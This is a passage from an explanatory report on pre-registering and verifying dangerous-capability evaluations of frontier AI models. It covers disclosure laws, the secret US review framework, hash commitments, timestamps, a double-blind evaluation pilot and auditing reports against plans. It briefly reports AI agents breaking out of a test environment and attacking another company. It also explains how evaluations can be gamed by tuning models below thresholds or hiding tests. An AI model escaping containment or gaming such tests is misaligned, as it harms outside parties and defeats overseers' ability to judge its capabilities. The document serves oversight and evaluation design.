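| Public registry with delayed release | The developer and people it invites, then everyone | The same people, then everyone | The plan opens on the set date and reveals that a test was planned |
| Government institute | Its staff, and perhaps other agencies | Its staff | The institute can ask why; the public may never hear of the test |
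| Other third party | The people named in the agreement | The third party | Depends on whether the agreement lets the third party speak |

### What should stay secret

There are good reasons not to publish every detail of a dangerous capability evaluation. If the 100 hacking tasks are on a public web page, a company that collects training data from the web may collect them, along with any posted solutions. The model might then solve a task from memory, and its score would overstate what it could do against unfamiliar software. Because a high score holds back the release, such leaks would tend to cause false alarms.

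Deliberate tuning, also a risk with standing protocols, lowers the score instead. Hiding the tasks from the public does not prevent this tuning if the developer wrote them or has a copy. The argument therefore supports secrecy only when an outside evaluator supplies the tasks and keeps them from the developer.

The third reason is that some protocols are dangerous to publish. A biology test might describe the steps at which amateurs usually fail, and a good elicitation set-up for a hacking test might show criminals how to get more out of a model they already have. The harm from publishing these details could exceed the benefits of pre-registration.

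Confidential lodging requires the public to trust the custodian. Outsiders can't distinguish an institute that compared the report with the plan and found no change from one that never opened the file. If the custodian also ran the test, the public is relying on one organisation to plan the work, do it and certify that it kept to the plan.

However, most of the protocol doesn't need to be secret. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, drew a line of this kind when it covertly tested whether four popular AI models would help to plan a terrorist attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the GAO published its findings but withheld the prompts and the specific "recipes" for the attacks. The GAO drew its line in a report on finished work. A developer can draw a similar one before the test begins,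 as in this division of the invented hacking protocol:

| Field | Public entry | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Question and threat | The type of harm, and what a low score does not rule out | Any attack route that is dangerous to describe |
| Model version | The rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the safeguards in place | The model's internal name before launch |
| Earlier results | Scores of earlier models, and the number of prompts tried | The prompts |
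| Tasks and scoring | Number and general type of tasks, dataset version, how the developer marks them | The tasks, the hidden codes and the scoring software |
| Elicitation | Staff, days, computing budget and stopping rule | The practice tasks, and any tools too dangerous to share |
| Runs, refusals, crashes and cheating | All the rules | The list of error messages that permit a restart |
| Primary outcome, threshold and decision rule | Everything | Nothing |
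| Analysis and publication date | Everything | Nothing |

With this public entry, a reader could check that the developer made four runs, counted the highest and compared it with 40. The reader couldn't check whether the developer replaced ten difficult tasks with easier ones halfway through, so a custodian still has to hold the confidential file. If the public entry included a hash of that file, the custodian could confirm that the file is the version the entry refers to.

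Publishing the threshold doesn't give the developer a new target in this example, because the developer set it. A criminal would also learn very little from "40 out of 100" without the tasks. Publication is riskier if a government sets the threshold for someone else's model, because the developer may then train the model to score just below it. An entry in March could also alert competitors to a release in June. Leaving out the model's name would reduce that problem, though competitors could still learn something from the developer's name and the timing.

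### What developers already have to publish or file

Developers already give regulators and the public many documents, and it would be convenient if some of them counted as registration. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must write a safety framework explaining how they assess risks and decide which are acceptable. They must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of confirming the framework. They must also give the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they are acting in good faith and provide an interim report.

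The model report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see how the model behaved. The public gets summarised versions of the framework and the model report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

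The AI Act itself requires developers to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. For models with systemic risk, this documentation covers the evaluation strategy, including its criteria, metrics and results. It is the closest of these documents in content to a registered protocol. But the requirement does not oblige developers to write down the criteria before they see the results, or to lodge a dated copy with anyone.

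Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework on their websites that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of those risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

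SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This leaves a useful public record, but the developer seems able to raise a threshold, release a model that would have exceeded the old one, and publish the change a few weeks later. A registered protocol would show readers which threshold was in force when the test began.

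New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. It requires a published framework and a report for each new model, and large developers must also register with the state. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, but that duty doesn't seem to have survived the amendments. The record would have been much like the method part of a protocol, although this bill, too, would have let developers write it during or after the test.

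The main shortfall in all three jurisdictions is timing. If the developer runs the hacking test in March and releases the model in June, the law may not require anything about that test until June. A framework exists beforehand, but it applies to many models and may say only that the company will test for "significant help to attackers". It would not usually specify that solving 40 tasks out of 100 counts as significant, or that the highest score from four runs is the one used. If the developer cancels the release, the public may never hear of the test. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, but those summaries are confidential.

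The AI Office could close much of this gap by asking companies to file the protocol for each major evaluation before the first run whose results count, and to cite it in the model report. This would be a small change, since the office already receives unredacted documents.

### The US framework that nobody outside can read

The United States has tried a more secretive arrangement. EO 14409, the executive order behind the National Security Agency's classified cyber test, also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Among other things, the framework is meant to let developers help choose the "trusted partners" who will get a model before the public. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), classifies the benchmarking process but does not say that the framework is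 classified. It also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence.

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given the government comments on a draft. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller companies and developers of open-source models were mostly left out.

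This division is hard to defend on the usual grounds for secrecy. The large developers have seen the rules, and they have the most to gain from knowing how the government will judge their models. The order also allows officials to share the classified assessments with developers "as appropriate". If officials share the threshold, it would be hidden from the public but known to the companies that could tune their models to stay below it.

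The best case for secrecy, made in a Semafor column, is that the reviews give the government a head start on new capabilities for cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private. That is a good reason to hide the tasks and perhaps the threshold, but a weaker reason to hide the procedure. The same column concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling". More than two dozen organisations on the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing among other things that secrecy could entrench the largest companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor a developer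 has to release the results of a review or disclose that it took place. People know that the government reviewed Astra because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies shut out of early access can't find out why. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The complaint adds that independent evaluators studying that failure can't tell whether the government tests for it, so they may duplicate the government's work or leave a gap.

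Protect Democracy does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so even if it wins everything it asks for, the public will learn how a review works and who takes part, but not what score would count as dangerous or whether that score has changed.

The White House's science office released the first records in September, but it had redacted nearly all of the content of the 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

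Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of document. On 30 October, the government answered that it would withhold everything it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The fullest account of the letter is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It lists three kinds of record:

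- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 letters and emails that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model

The government says that releasing the material could gravely damage national security. It also relies on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and legal protections for advice within government. A company's customer list is plausibly confidential. But the national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August an official defended withholding the framework in terms that implied it was unclassified. Either the official was mistaken, somebody classified the framework later, or the government has weak grounds for that part of its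 claim, and a court could decide which.

No court ruling or release appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the framework remains secret. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November, the American AI Security Act, would replace voluntary review with mandatory review. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency their models and information about their safety tests before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would guarantee that a custodian saw the tests, but that custodian would also evaluate the model and recommend conditions for its release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and are promising more oversight of AI companies. They could demand the framework when they take control in January.

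The framework is an example of confidential lodging without a public entry. Outsiders cannot list the models under review, see which version of the rules applied to each, or tell whether Astra and the next model faced the same threshold. The government could publish all of this except the threshold itself without revealing any test tasks.

### Registries of models and registries of protocols

Some proposed "AI registries" would list models rather than evaluation protocols. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a central database of frontier models. Before releasing a model to the public, the developer would report its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security arrangements, and the method and results of any evaluations. The developer would then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The AI Act provides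 for a much more limited version, a public list of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

A model registry has one entry for each model or family of models, and a protocol registry would have one for each test. If a developer ran fourteen evaluations on a new model and liked the results of nine, it could enter only those nine in the model registry just before release. In a protocol registry, the other five would already have entries, and anyone could ask what happened to them. If the developer cancelled the model after a bad score, the model registry might have no record of it, because registration is due only before public deployment.

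The two would work well together, because a model's entry could list the identifiers of all its registered tests, and a customer could see at once which had no results. McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of their turnover and requiring third parties that use frontier models to check that the models are registered. A protocol registry could borrow the second measure, which resembles the journal editors' refusal to publish unregistered trials. If large customers refused to buy a model whose tests had no registered protocols, developers would have a commercial reason to register them.

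ClinicalTrials.gov already has most of the features a protocol registry would need. Each study gets a permanent identifier that authors can cite. The registry records when it received the entry and displays every later version, so a reader can compare the primary outcome listed in March with the one listed in June. Staff check entries for obvious errors and missing information before posting them. If a sponsor stops a trial early, the entry remains and shows that the trial was stopped.

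The most useful feature of clinical trial registries may be the expected completion date. For many trials, US law requires results within a year of that date, so outsiders can calculate which are overdue. Researchers at the University of Oxford have done this systematically and published the names of sponsors that missed the deadline. They needed no inside information because the entries were public before the results existed. A registry for frontier model tests would need a much shorter deadline, such as the day of the model's release or a fixed date a few months after the test.

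But the new registry should differ from ClinicalTrials.gov in three ways. It would need compulsory fields for the threshold, the decision rule and the treatment of cheating, which trial registration lacks. It should label an entry "pre-registered" only if the developer submitted it before the first counted run. It would also need a secure place for confidential files, or links to custodians that hold them. It could still meet ICMJE's objection to hidden entries by publishing every test's title, date, organisation, threshold and due date, even when the tasks are secret.

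No public registry dedicated to tests of frontier models appears to exist. A government could be keeping a confidential one, but the public couldn't use it to check anything. The proposals for pre-registering AI evaluations rely on other repositories or leave the choice of custodian open. For now, a developer can put the public entry for the hacking test on OSF and give the confidential file to a university or an auditor that has no part in the testing. OSF won't announce whether the results appeared on time, so the developer should also authorise the custodian of the confidential file to do so on 1 July 2027.

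## How to prove the date without revealing the test

A developer can keep its tasks secret and still let the public check when it settled on them. If it puts a hash of the confidential file in the public entry in March, any later change to the file would produce a different hash. Readers then need only a reason to believe that the hash dates from March, and some kinds of date are much easier to forge than others.

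### Who could forge the date

The weakest evidence is the date that a computer attaches to a file, because whoever controls the computer's clock can choose the date. Keyfactor, a company that sells digital certificates, gives the example of someone who wants to sign a document at 5pm with a certificate that expired ten minutes earlier, so they set the clock back to 4pm and sign.

A commit (a saved version of the files in a code repository) has the same weakness. Git, the version-control program most programmers use, takes the date from the committer's computer. Each commit includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an old version changes the identifiers of all later ones. But a developer that owns the repository can rebuild the whole history with any dates it likes, and only people with an earlier copy would notice.

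A registry such as OSF dates each entry itself, so a developer could backdate one only by breaking into the registry or persuading its staff to alter the record. That seems unlikely, so a registry's date is probably good enough for most tests. But readers have to trust the registry, and it has to stay online.

A signed timestamp still proves the date if the registry closes. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), an internet standard also called RFC 3161, describes the usual method. The developer sends only the hash to a time-stamping authority, a third party that vouches for dates, so the authority never sees the protocol. The authority adds a unique number and the time from a trustworthy clock, signs the result and returns it as a "token". *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second, which is far more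 precise than a model test needs.

To check a token, a reader hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the token. The reader then verifies the authority's signature and confirms that the authority's certificate traces back to a trusted source and has not been revoked. Criipto, which sells timestamping services, adds that the certificate has to be valid at the time of the check. A developer that expects questions years later should therefore get a new timestamp on the old token before the certificate expires. Only the authority, or someone who steals its signing key, could forge the date. Using two unrelated authorities would reduce that risk.

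The strongest method is an append-only public log, a list that people can add to but not delete from. Each new entry depends on a hash of the earlier ones. If the log's operator added an entry in June and dated it March, it would have to recompute everything since March, and anyone who had saved a copy in the meantime could see the difference. The operator could still show different versions to different people, so those who keep copies have to compare them. Public blockchains work similarly, with copies on thousands of computers.

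| Method | Who could forge the date | Can outsiders count the developer's protocols? |
|---|---|---|
| File date or repository commit | The developer alone | Only in a public repository whose history the developer hasn't rewritten |
| Registry's own timestamp | Registry staff, or someone who breaks in | Yes, if the entries are public |
| Signed timestamp | The authority, or someone with its signing key | No |
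| Append-only public log | The operator, if nobody compares copies | Yes, if entries name the developer |

A signed timestamp gives stronger evidence of the date than a registry does, but it is private, so a developer could timestamp fifty protocols without anybody knowing. For the hacking test, it makes sense to put the hash in the public OSF entry and also get a signed timestamp for it, which takes a few minutes.

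### A sealed commitment, step by step

Cryptographers call this technique a commitment. It resembles sealing a prediction in an envelope before an election and opening it afterwards. For the protocol with 100 hacking tasks, the steps would be:

1. The developer puts the protocol, the tasks, the scoring software and the other attachments into one archive.
2. It generates a random string of 64 characters, using the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f, and adds it to the archive.
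3. It computes the archive's hash with SHA-256, a public formula that turns a file of any size into another string of 64 such characters.
4. It publishes the hash in the registry entry, gets a signed timestamp, and gives a copy of the archive to the custodian.
5. It runs the test.
6. It releases the archive, including the random string. Anyone can now recompute the hash and compare it with the one from step 4.

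This works because nobody knows a practical way to recover the archive from the hash, or to make a second archive with the same hash. The developer therefore can't replace the protocol after seeing the score. The older formulas MD5 and SHA-1 are less safe. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash under each, so a developer could prepare two protocols and decide later which to reveal.

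The developer has to keep the exact archive that it hashed. Even saving a text file with different line endings changes the hash, and an honest developer would then seem to have altered its plan.

Releasing the archive may be impossible if the tasks are dangerous, and wasteful if the developer wants to use them again. It can instead hash each task separately, with a different random string for each, and publish the list of 100 hashes. After the test, an outside checker picks 20 tasks at random. The developer shows the checker those tasks and their strings, and the checker compares them with the records of the runs. If the developer had replaced ten of the 100 tasks after registering them, the chance that the sample would miss all ten is:

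(80 × 79 × … × 71) / (100 × 99 × … × 91) ≈ 0.095

The checker would therefore catch the change about nine times out of ten, provided the records are genuine, and the other 80 tasks would stay secret.

### How a commitment fails

A developer can publish the hashes of many files and reveal only one of the files. The same trick works on AsPredicted, where a developer can register three thresholds privately and reveal only one. The hashes, however, can be public, because nobody can tell from them that the files concern the same test.

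Readers should accept a hash only if it appeared beforehand in a public entry with the test's title and a due date. The entry should give the threshold in plain text, so that the hash covers only what must stay secret. The developer could still seal three different task lists, so it should state in the entry that it has sealed no other version, and explain any other hash it has published.

A developer can also publish one hash and never reveal the file. If the model solves 60 hacking tasks, the developer may prefer not to report the result, and the hash alone doesn't show that the test was about hacking. To address this, the developer can give the file and the random string used in the hash to a custodian before the run, and leave the custodian free to announce a missing report. The deposit also guards against accidents, because nobody can verify the hash if the developer loses its only copy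 of the random string.

A hash doesn't hide content that is short enough to guess. If a developer publishes the hash of its secret threshold, "40", anyone can hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the match in less than a second. A long document is no safer if readers already know everything in it except one number, as they would with a published template. Adding the random string prevents this because the string has 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values, and a guesser would have to try all of them with each threshold. The string has to come from a proper random generator, since a project name or a date would be easy to guess. The developer must also keep the string secret until it reveals the file.

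The most serious failure occurs when a developer runs the test before publishing the hash. A timestamp shows that a plan existed by a given date, but not when testing began. A developer could run the 100 tasks in February, see the model solve 43, write a protocol with a threshold of 50, and get a valid timestamp in March. An append-only log would not help, because the date on the plan is correct.

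To show that a run took place after registration, the developer can include something in it that could not have existed earlier. For example, the developer could seal 300 tasks and register a rule that uses next week's lottery numbers to select the 100 that count. Nobody could have known which tasks the draw would select, so a run on exactly those 100 almost certainly came after it. However, the developer could have tried all 300 beforehand and set its threshold accordingly. If an outside body supplied new tasks after the developer published the hash, the developer could not have tried those tasks in advance.

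### A study that locked its own rules

Zhang's study of physics reasoning, from July 2026, used hashes to lock its plans. For each of the three invented or historical worlds, Zhang wrote a file with the predictions, the pass criteria for every stage, the exact prompts and the scripts that judge the answers. Zhang then wrote the file's SHA-256 hash into its header and marked that version with a Git tag, a label that points to a particular commit. Whenever somebody commits or proposes a change, a program recomputes the hash and blocks the change if it doesn't match the header. The paper prints the hashes of all five locked files. (Two of the worlds had two rounds.)

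Writing a hash into a file changes the file's hash, so this hash presumably covers everything except the line that contains it. Anyone who copies the method should state which part of the file to hash, or readers may compute a different hash and suspect tampering.

The check protects well against accidents and against a collaborator who quietly loosens a criterion, but much less well against the repository's owner, who could change the file and the header together and still pass. Zhang argues that the Git history would show such a change, which is true unless the owner rewrites the history too. According to the study's repository, *PhysLit* (dongzhang84, 2026), the first result dates from 11 May 2026 and the predictions were locked before any "production trial". The hash in the repository matches the one in the paper, but both come from Zhang, and the paper does not mention an outside timestamp.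 Nothing suggests that Zhang backdated anything, but a registry or a time-stamping authority would have let readers verify the date.

Zhang also set a rule for flaws in a locked criterion. The old file stays unchanged, the corrected version gets a new tag and hash, and any report of results under the new version must note the deviation. The paper describes no case in which Zhang found such a flaw, so it doesn't show how well the rule works.

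Zhang reports changing the prompt between rounds for two of the worlds, adding a paragraph that asked the models for the smallest possible set of rules, then locking the new version and running the test again. More trials passed in the second round, and the headline results for those worlds, 6 out of 15 in each, come from it. Readers can see both locks, which is better than most studies offer. But Zhang appears to have changed the prompt after seeing the first results, and the second hash can show only that the new prompt came before the second run.

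The study also had a fault that needed no new version. In the hardest world, an AI judge had to check whether answers contained banned words such as "energy". It sometimes reported words that were not in the answer, or objected to words that were not on the list. The other judge disputed 18 of its verdicts, and 16 of those had one of these errors. Zhang could correct them under the locked rule for disputed verdicts, without changing the criterion. Because a hash locks in any bad rules too, the protocol needs its repair rules before the developer seals it.

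### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Hashes hide a test until the developer or evaluator reveals it, but an outside evaluator also has to hide its questions while the test is running. If the evaluator sends them to a model over the internet in the usual way, the model's owner can read them. The owner can promise not to keep records, but the questions may still leak into a later model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. The owner could instead give the evaluator a copy of the model, but companies rarely do this because a copy would be so valuable to a competitor.

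In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids both risks. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluator could not see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's answers either.

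AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

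The pilot relied on a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The process has several steps:

1. One party starts the enclave, which in the pilot ran on Google's cloud. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software inside. Both parties check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.
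3. Google sends in the model and the evaluator sends in its prompts, each through an encrypted connection.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own, but the system is designed to allow the hidden parts to use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. The code runs once both parties have approved it, and the results go to whoever they agreed should receive them.

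Google's model did not fully meet the fourth condition. It needed proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code. Trask and colleagues disclose this and report that AVERI knew about it and accepted it. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't rebuild part of the enclave's software to confirm its hash, and that Google's own services sign and verify the report on what is running.

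These exceptions matter because the guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model under test. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests, though probably less than if it had sent Google the prompts and relied on a promise not to keep them.

The pilot succeeded as a demonstration. Both evaluations ran, and no one has reported a leak of either side's secrets. It went further than a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's institute tested a similar system with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask and colleagues report a computing overhead of under 5% and say the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review.

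Their report gives no scores, so it shows that the method works but not how safe the model is. It also describes no threshold, decision rule or analysis plan fixed in advance. MLCommons had defined what counts as a violation for its benchmark, and AVERI's staff graded the answers, but the report does not specify how many violations would have been a cause for concern. On the published evidence, the pilot solved the secrecy problem but was not a pre-registered test.

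An evaluator could combine the two. Before the run, AVERI could publish a threshold and hashes of its prompts and grading instructions. The enclave could then sign a record of the prompts it ran, and a reader could check that they matched the registered hash. Because the answers were graded by people outside the enclave, a custodian would still have to check that the graders followed the registered instructions.

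### Tests that nobody registered

A timestamp is evidence that a file existed at a given time, but it can't show that the registered test was the only one the developer ran. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the highest scorer. If that developer had registered the winning version and tested it again, every date and hash would have been correct, but they would not have revealed the other 26 versions.

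When testing for a dangerous capability, the developer would look for the lowest score instead. It could write five lists of 100 hacking tasks, try the model on all five in private, and register the list on which the model did worst. The score would probably stay low in the registered runs, because a model tends to succeed and fail at the same tasks each time.

A double-blind test makes this harder, because Google could not rehearse on prompts it had never seen or rerun them without the evaluator. But a developer could still commission five such tests and mention only one. To detect that, an auditor would need the company's contracts with evaluators and its records of what it ran on its own computers.

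## Recording changes and checking the report against the plan

The invented hacking test is unlikely to run exactly as the developer registered it. A task may turn out to be broken, the company may finish a new checkpoint halfway through the runs, or an engineer may find a much better prompt two days after the team has locked the set-up. Changing the plan is often right. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality*, a check on early pre-registered psychology studies, that sticking to a faulty plan makes a study worse. But a developer that wants a lower score can also call its changes repairs, so developers have to record each change in a way that lets readers judge it.

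### Writing an amendment

An amendment is a new, dated version of the protocol. The developer lodges it with the same custodian before acting on it, and includes:

- the old wording and the new wording
- the reason for the change
- which runs had started or finished
- who had seen any scores, or anything from which they could guess the scores

The last entry needs the most care. "Nobody had seen the results" is too vague, because an engineer who watches the logs for crashes can often tell whether the model is doing well. A better entry would be "Runs 1 and 2 have finished. Two engineers have read the crash logs. Nobody has opened the scores." An auditor could check this against the company's access records.

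The AEA RCT Registry, which the American Economic Association runs for randomised trials, keeps a change log that lists the old and new value of every field a researcher edits. In January 2026 one team changed the start date of its trial from 1 September 2025 to 26 January 2026. It also noted that it had put its analysis plan on OSF on 21 January because technical problems had kept it from uploading the plan to the registry. If OSF's own record shows the same date, the plan was posted five days before the new start date.

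The developer should report the results of the original and amended analyses side by side and label all other analyses exploratory. If the original analysis can no longer be run, the developer should explain why.

A new checkpoint needs its own registration, not just an amendment to the existing one. Suppose the company gives the model more safety training after two of the four planned runs and wants to test the new version instead. It should report the two finished runs on the old version, then register a separate test of the new version with four new runs.

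If somebody finds a better elicitation method after the team has locked the set-up, the team should finish the registered runs and then make four more with the new method. The extra runs are exploratory, but their results should not be discounted as much as exploratory results in medicine. When a drug seems to help a group of patients that nobody named beforehand, luck is a likely explanation. But a model that retrieves 55 of the 100 hidden codes with a new harness has shown that it can retrieve them. The developer should therefore act on a high exploratory score but should not rely on a low one.

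A developer could write this asymmetry into the protocol. Once anyone has seen a score, a change would be allowed to raise the score used to decide on release, but not to lower it. This rule will cause some false alarms, because a team that tries enough set-ups will eventually get a lucky run.

### A justified change and an unjustified one

On the second day of the counted runs, the log shows that the server for task 57 is refusing every connection because a security certificate has expired, so no model could solve the task. The team has a stored solution to each task, which a human expert wrote to prove that the task is possible. An engineer runs all 100 solutions and finds that tasks 12 and 88 are broken too. Nobody has opened the scores yet. The team files an amendment the same day, repairs the three tasks, and lets the model attempt them in all four runs under the original limits.

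| | Broken tasks counted as failures | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 37 | 39 |
| Run 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Run 3 | 36 | 38 |
| Run 4 | 34 | 36 |
| Highest (primary outcome) | 39 | 41 |
| Average | 36.5 | 38.5 |

The repair moves the model across the threshold of 40, so the developer has to hold back the release. The change is justified because the fault was unrelated to the model's performance, and the team decided on the remedy before it knew the scores. The team also checked every task. If it had checked only the tasks the model failed, it would have found faults that lower the score but missed those that raise it, such as a hidden code left in a readable file.

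A week later a manager sees the 41 and suggests comparing the threshold with the average of the four runs, 38.5, which would allow the release. Using the average is statistically defensible, and the team could have registered that choice before the test.

The developer can't make the average its primary outcome now, because the manager would have had no reason to suggest the change if the highest run had scored 39. The report should give 41 as the primary outcome, and the release stays on hold. The developer can still report the average, which its plan required, and argue that the protocol for its next model should use it.

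Disclosing the switch wouldn't make it acceptable. If the developer wrote "we decided after seeing the results to use the average", it would mislead nobody about the analysis, but it would still have released a model it had promised to hold back.

### How to compare a model report with its registration

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked newly published clinical trials against their plans, and most of their procedure would work for model reports. With some adjustments, a reader would:

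1. Use the registry's history to find the version of the protocol in force when the first counted run began. Any later version is an amendment.
2. List everything that version promised, before looking for it in the report.
3. Read the whole report, including the appendices, and note where each promised item appears.
4. List any results that the plan did not mention and the report does not label as new.
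5. Ask a second person to repeat the check.
6. Send the findings to the developer for correction before publishing them.

The last step comes from Claesen and colleagues, who sent their assessments to the researchers whose work they had checked. After reading the replies, they changed 14 of 162 assessments, mostly because they had recorded a deviation that wasn't there.

For the hacking test, the reader would check six items:

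| Item | What to compare | What a discrepancy looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version in the report and the registered rule for choosing it | The plan specifies the first checkpoint submitted for release approval, but the report gives the score of the third |
| Task count | The number of tasks in the plan and in the reported score | The report gives "38 of 94", or a percentage without a count |
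| Exclusions | The tasks, attempts and runs left out, and the registered reasons for leaving them out | The report omits a run because of "infrastructure problems" that are not on the registered list of errors |
| Primary outcome | The measure, and how the developer combined the four runs | The report leads with the average and puts the highest run in an appendix |
| Threshold | The number, and the action that follows | The report describes the model as "below the level of concern" without mentioning 40, or compares it with the 50 tasks that professionals solve |
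| Missing results | All the developer's registered tests and their due dates | The developer registered tests with and without safeguards, but the report covers only the one with safeguards |

The reader has to start from the registry to find missing results, because a report doesn't show which tests it leaves out. The other checks depend on close reading. For example, Claesen and colleagues found researchers who had written "racial prejudice" in the plan and "racial bias" in the paper, which could be two names for the same measure.

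It is easier to make the opposite mistake and accept a different measurement as the planned one. Goldacre and colleagues complained that the report of a hepatitis C trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had left out a planned measurement of the virus at week 4. The editors replied that it was in one of the tables. But the table gave the result from the fourth week of treatment, and the planned measurement was four weeks after treatment ended. An ambiguous phrase such as "best of four" could cause the same confusion in a model report.

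Claesen and colleagues gave each item one of three grades: no deviation, all deviations disclosed, or at least one undisclosed deviation. When in doubt, they chose "no deviation", which they admit favoured vague plans. They also cite Heirene and colleagues, who reviewed 20 gambling studies and could not determine whether the researchers had followed the plan for 40.6% of the items scored. A checker of model reports should add a fourth grade, "cannot tell", or developers could be graded "no deviation" simply because they registered very little.

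Goldacre and colleagues followed the CONSORT guideline for reporting trials and counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers declared the change. This standard suits readers worried about selective reporting, but it is too lenient for a threshold that commits a developer to an action. A checker should flag any change to the threshold or the decision rule made after the results, even if the developer declared it.

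### What checkers found in medicine and psychology

Goldacre and colleagues examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals, all listed as CONSORT endorsers, published over six weeks in late 2015. The trial plans had specified 97 primary outcomes before the trials began. The published papers correctly reported 76% of these and 55% of the prespecified secondary outcomes. The papers also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

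Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that CONSORT does not allow. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about each of these trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, though the trials they published reported several unplanned ones. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planning outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". They seem to have missed that CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome as long as they declare it.

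Claesen and colleagues looked at every article that *Psychological Science* published from February 2015 to November 2017 with a "Preregistered" badge, which the journal awarded without reviewing the plans. The 23 articles came with 38 plans, but the team excluded 11. For four, it couldn't be sure which document was the final plan, and the other seven lacked basic details such as a sample size or an analysis.

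In two of the 27 remaining studies, the researchers followed the plan completely, and in one they disclosed every deviation. The other 24 contained at least one deviation that the researchers had not fully disclosed. The most common involved the analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). Some deviations were trivial, such as recruiting a few more people than planned, and Claesen and colleagues don't claim that anyone hid deviations deliberately. When asked, some researchers said that a reviewer had suggested the change or that the detail had seemed too minor to mention. These were among the first psychologists to register anything, so researchers have probably improved since then.

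These projects measured how often researchers departed from their plans without telling readers. Neither compared registered studies with unregistered ones, so they can't show whether registration improved anything. Without a written plan, the researchers might have departed even further from their intentions.

### Whether registration changes the results

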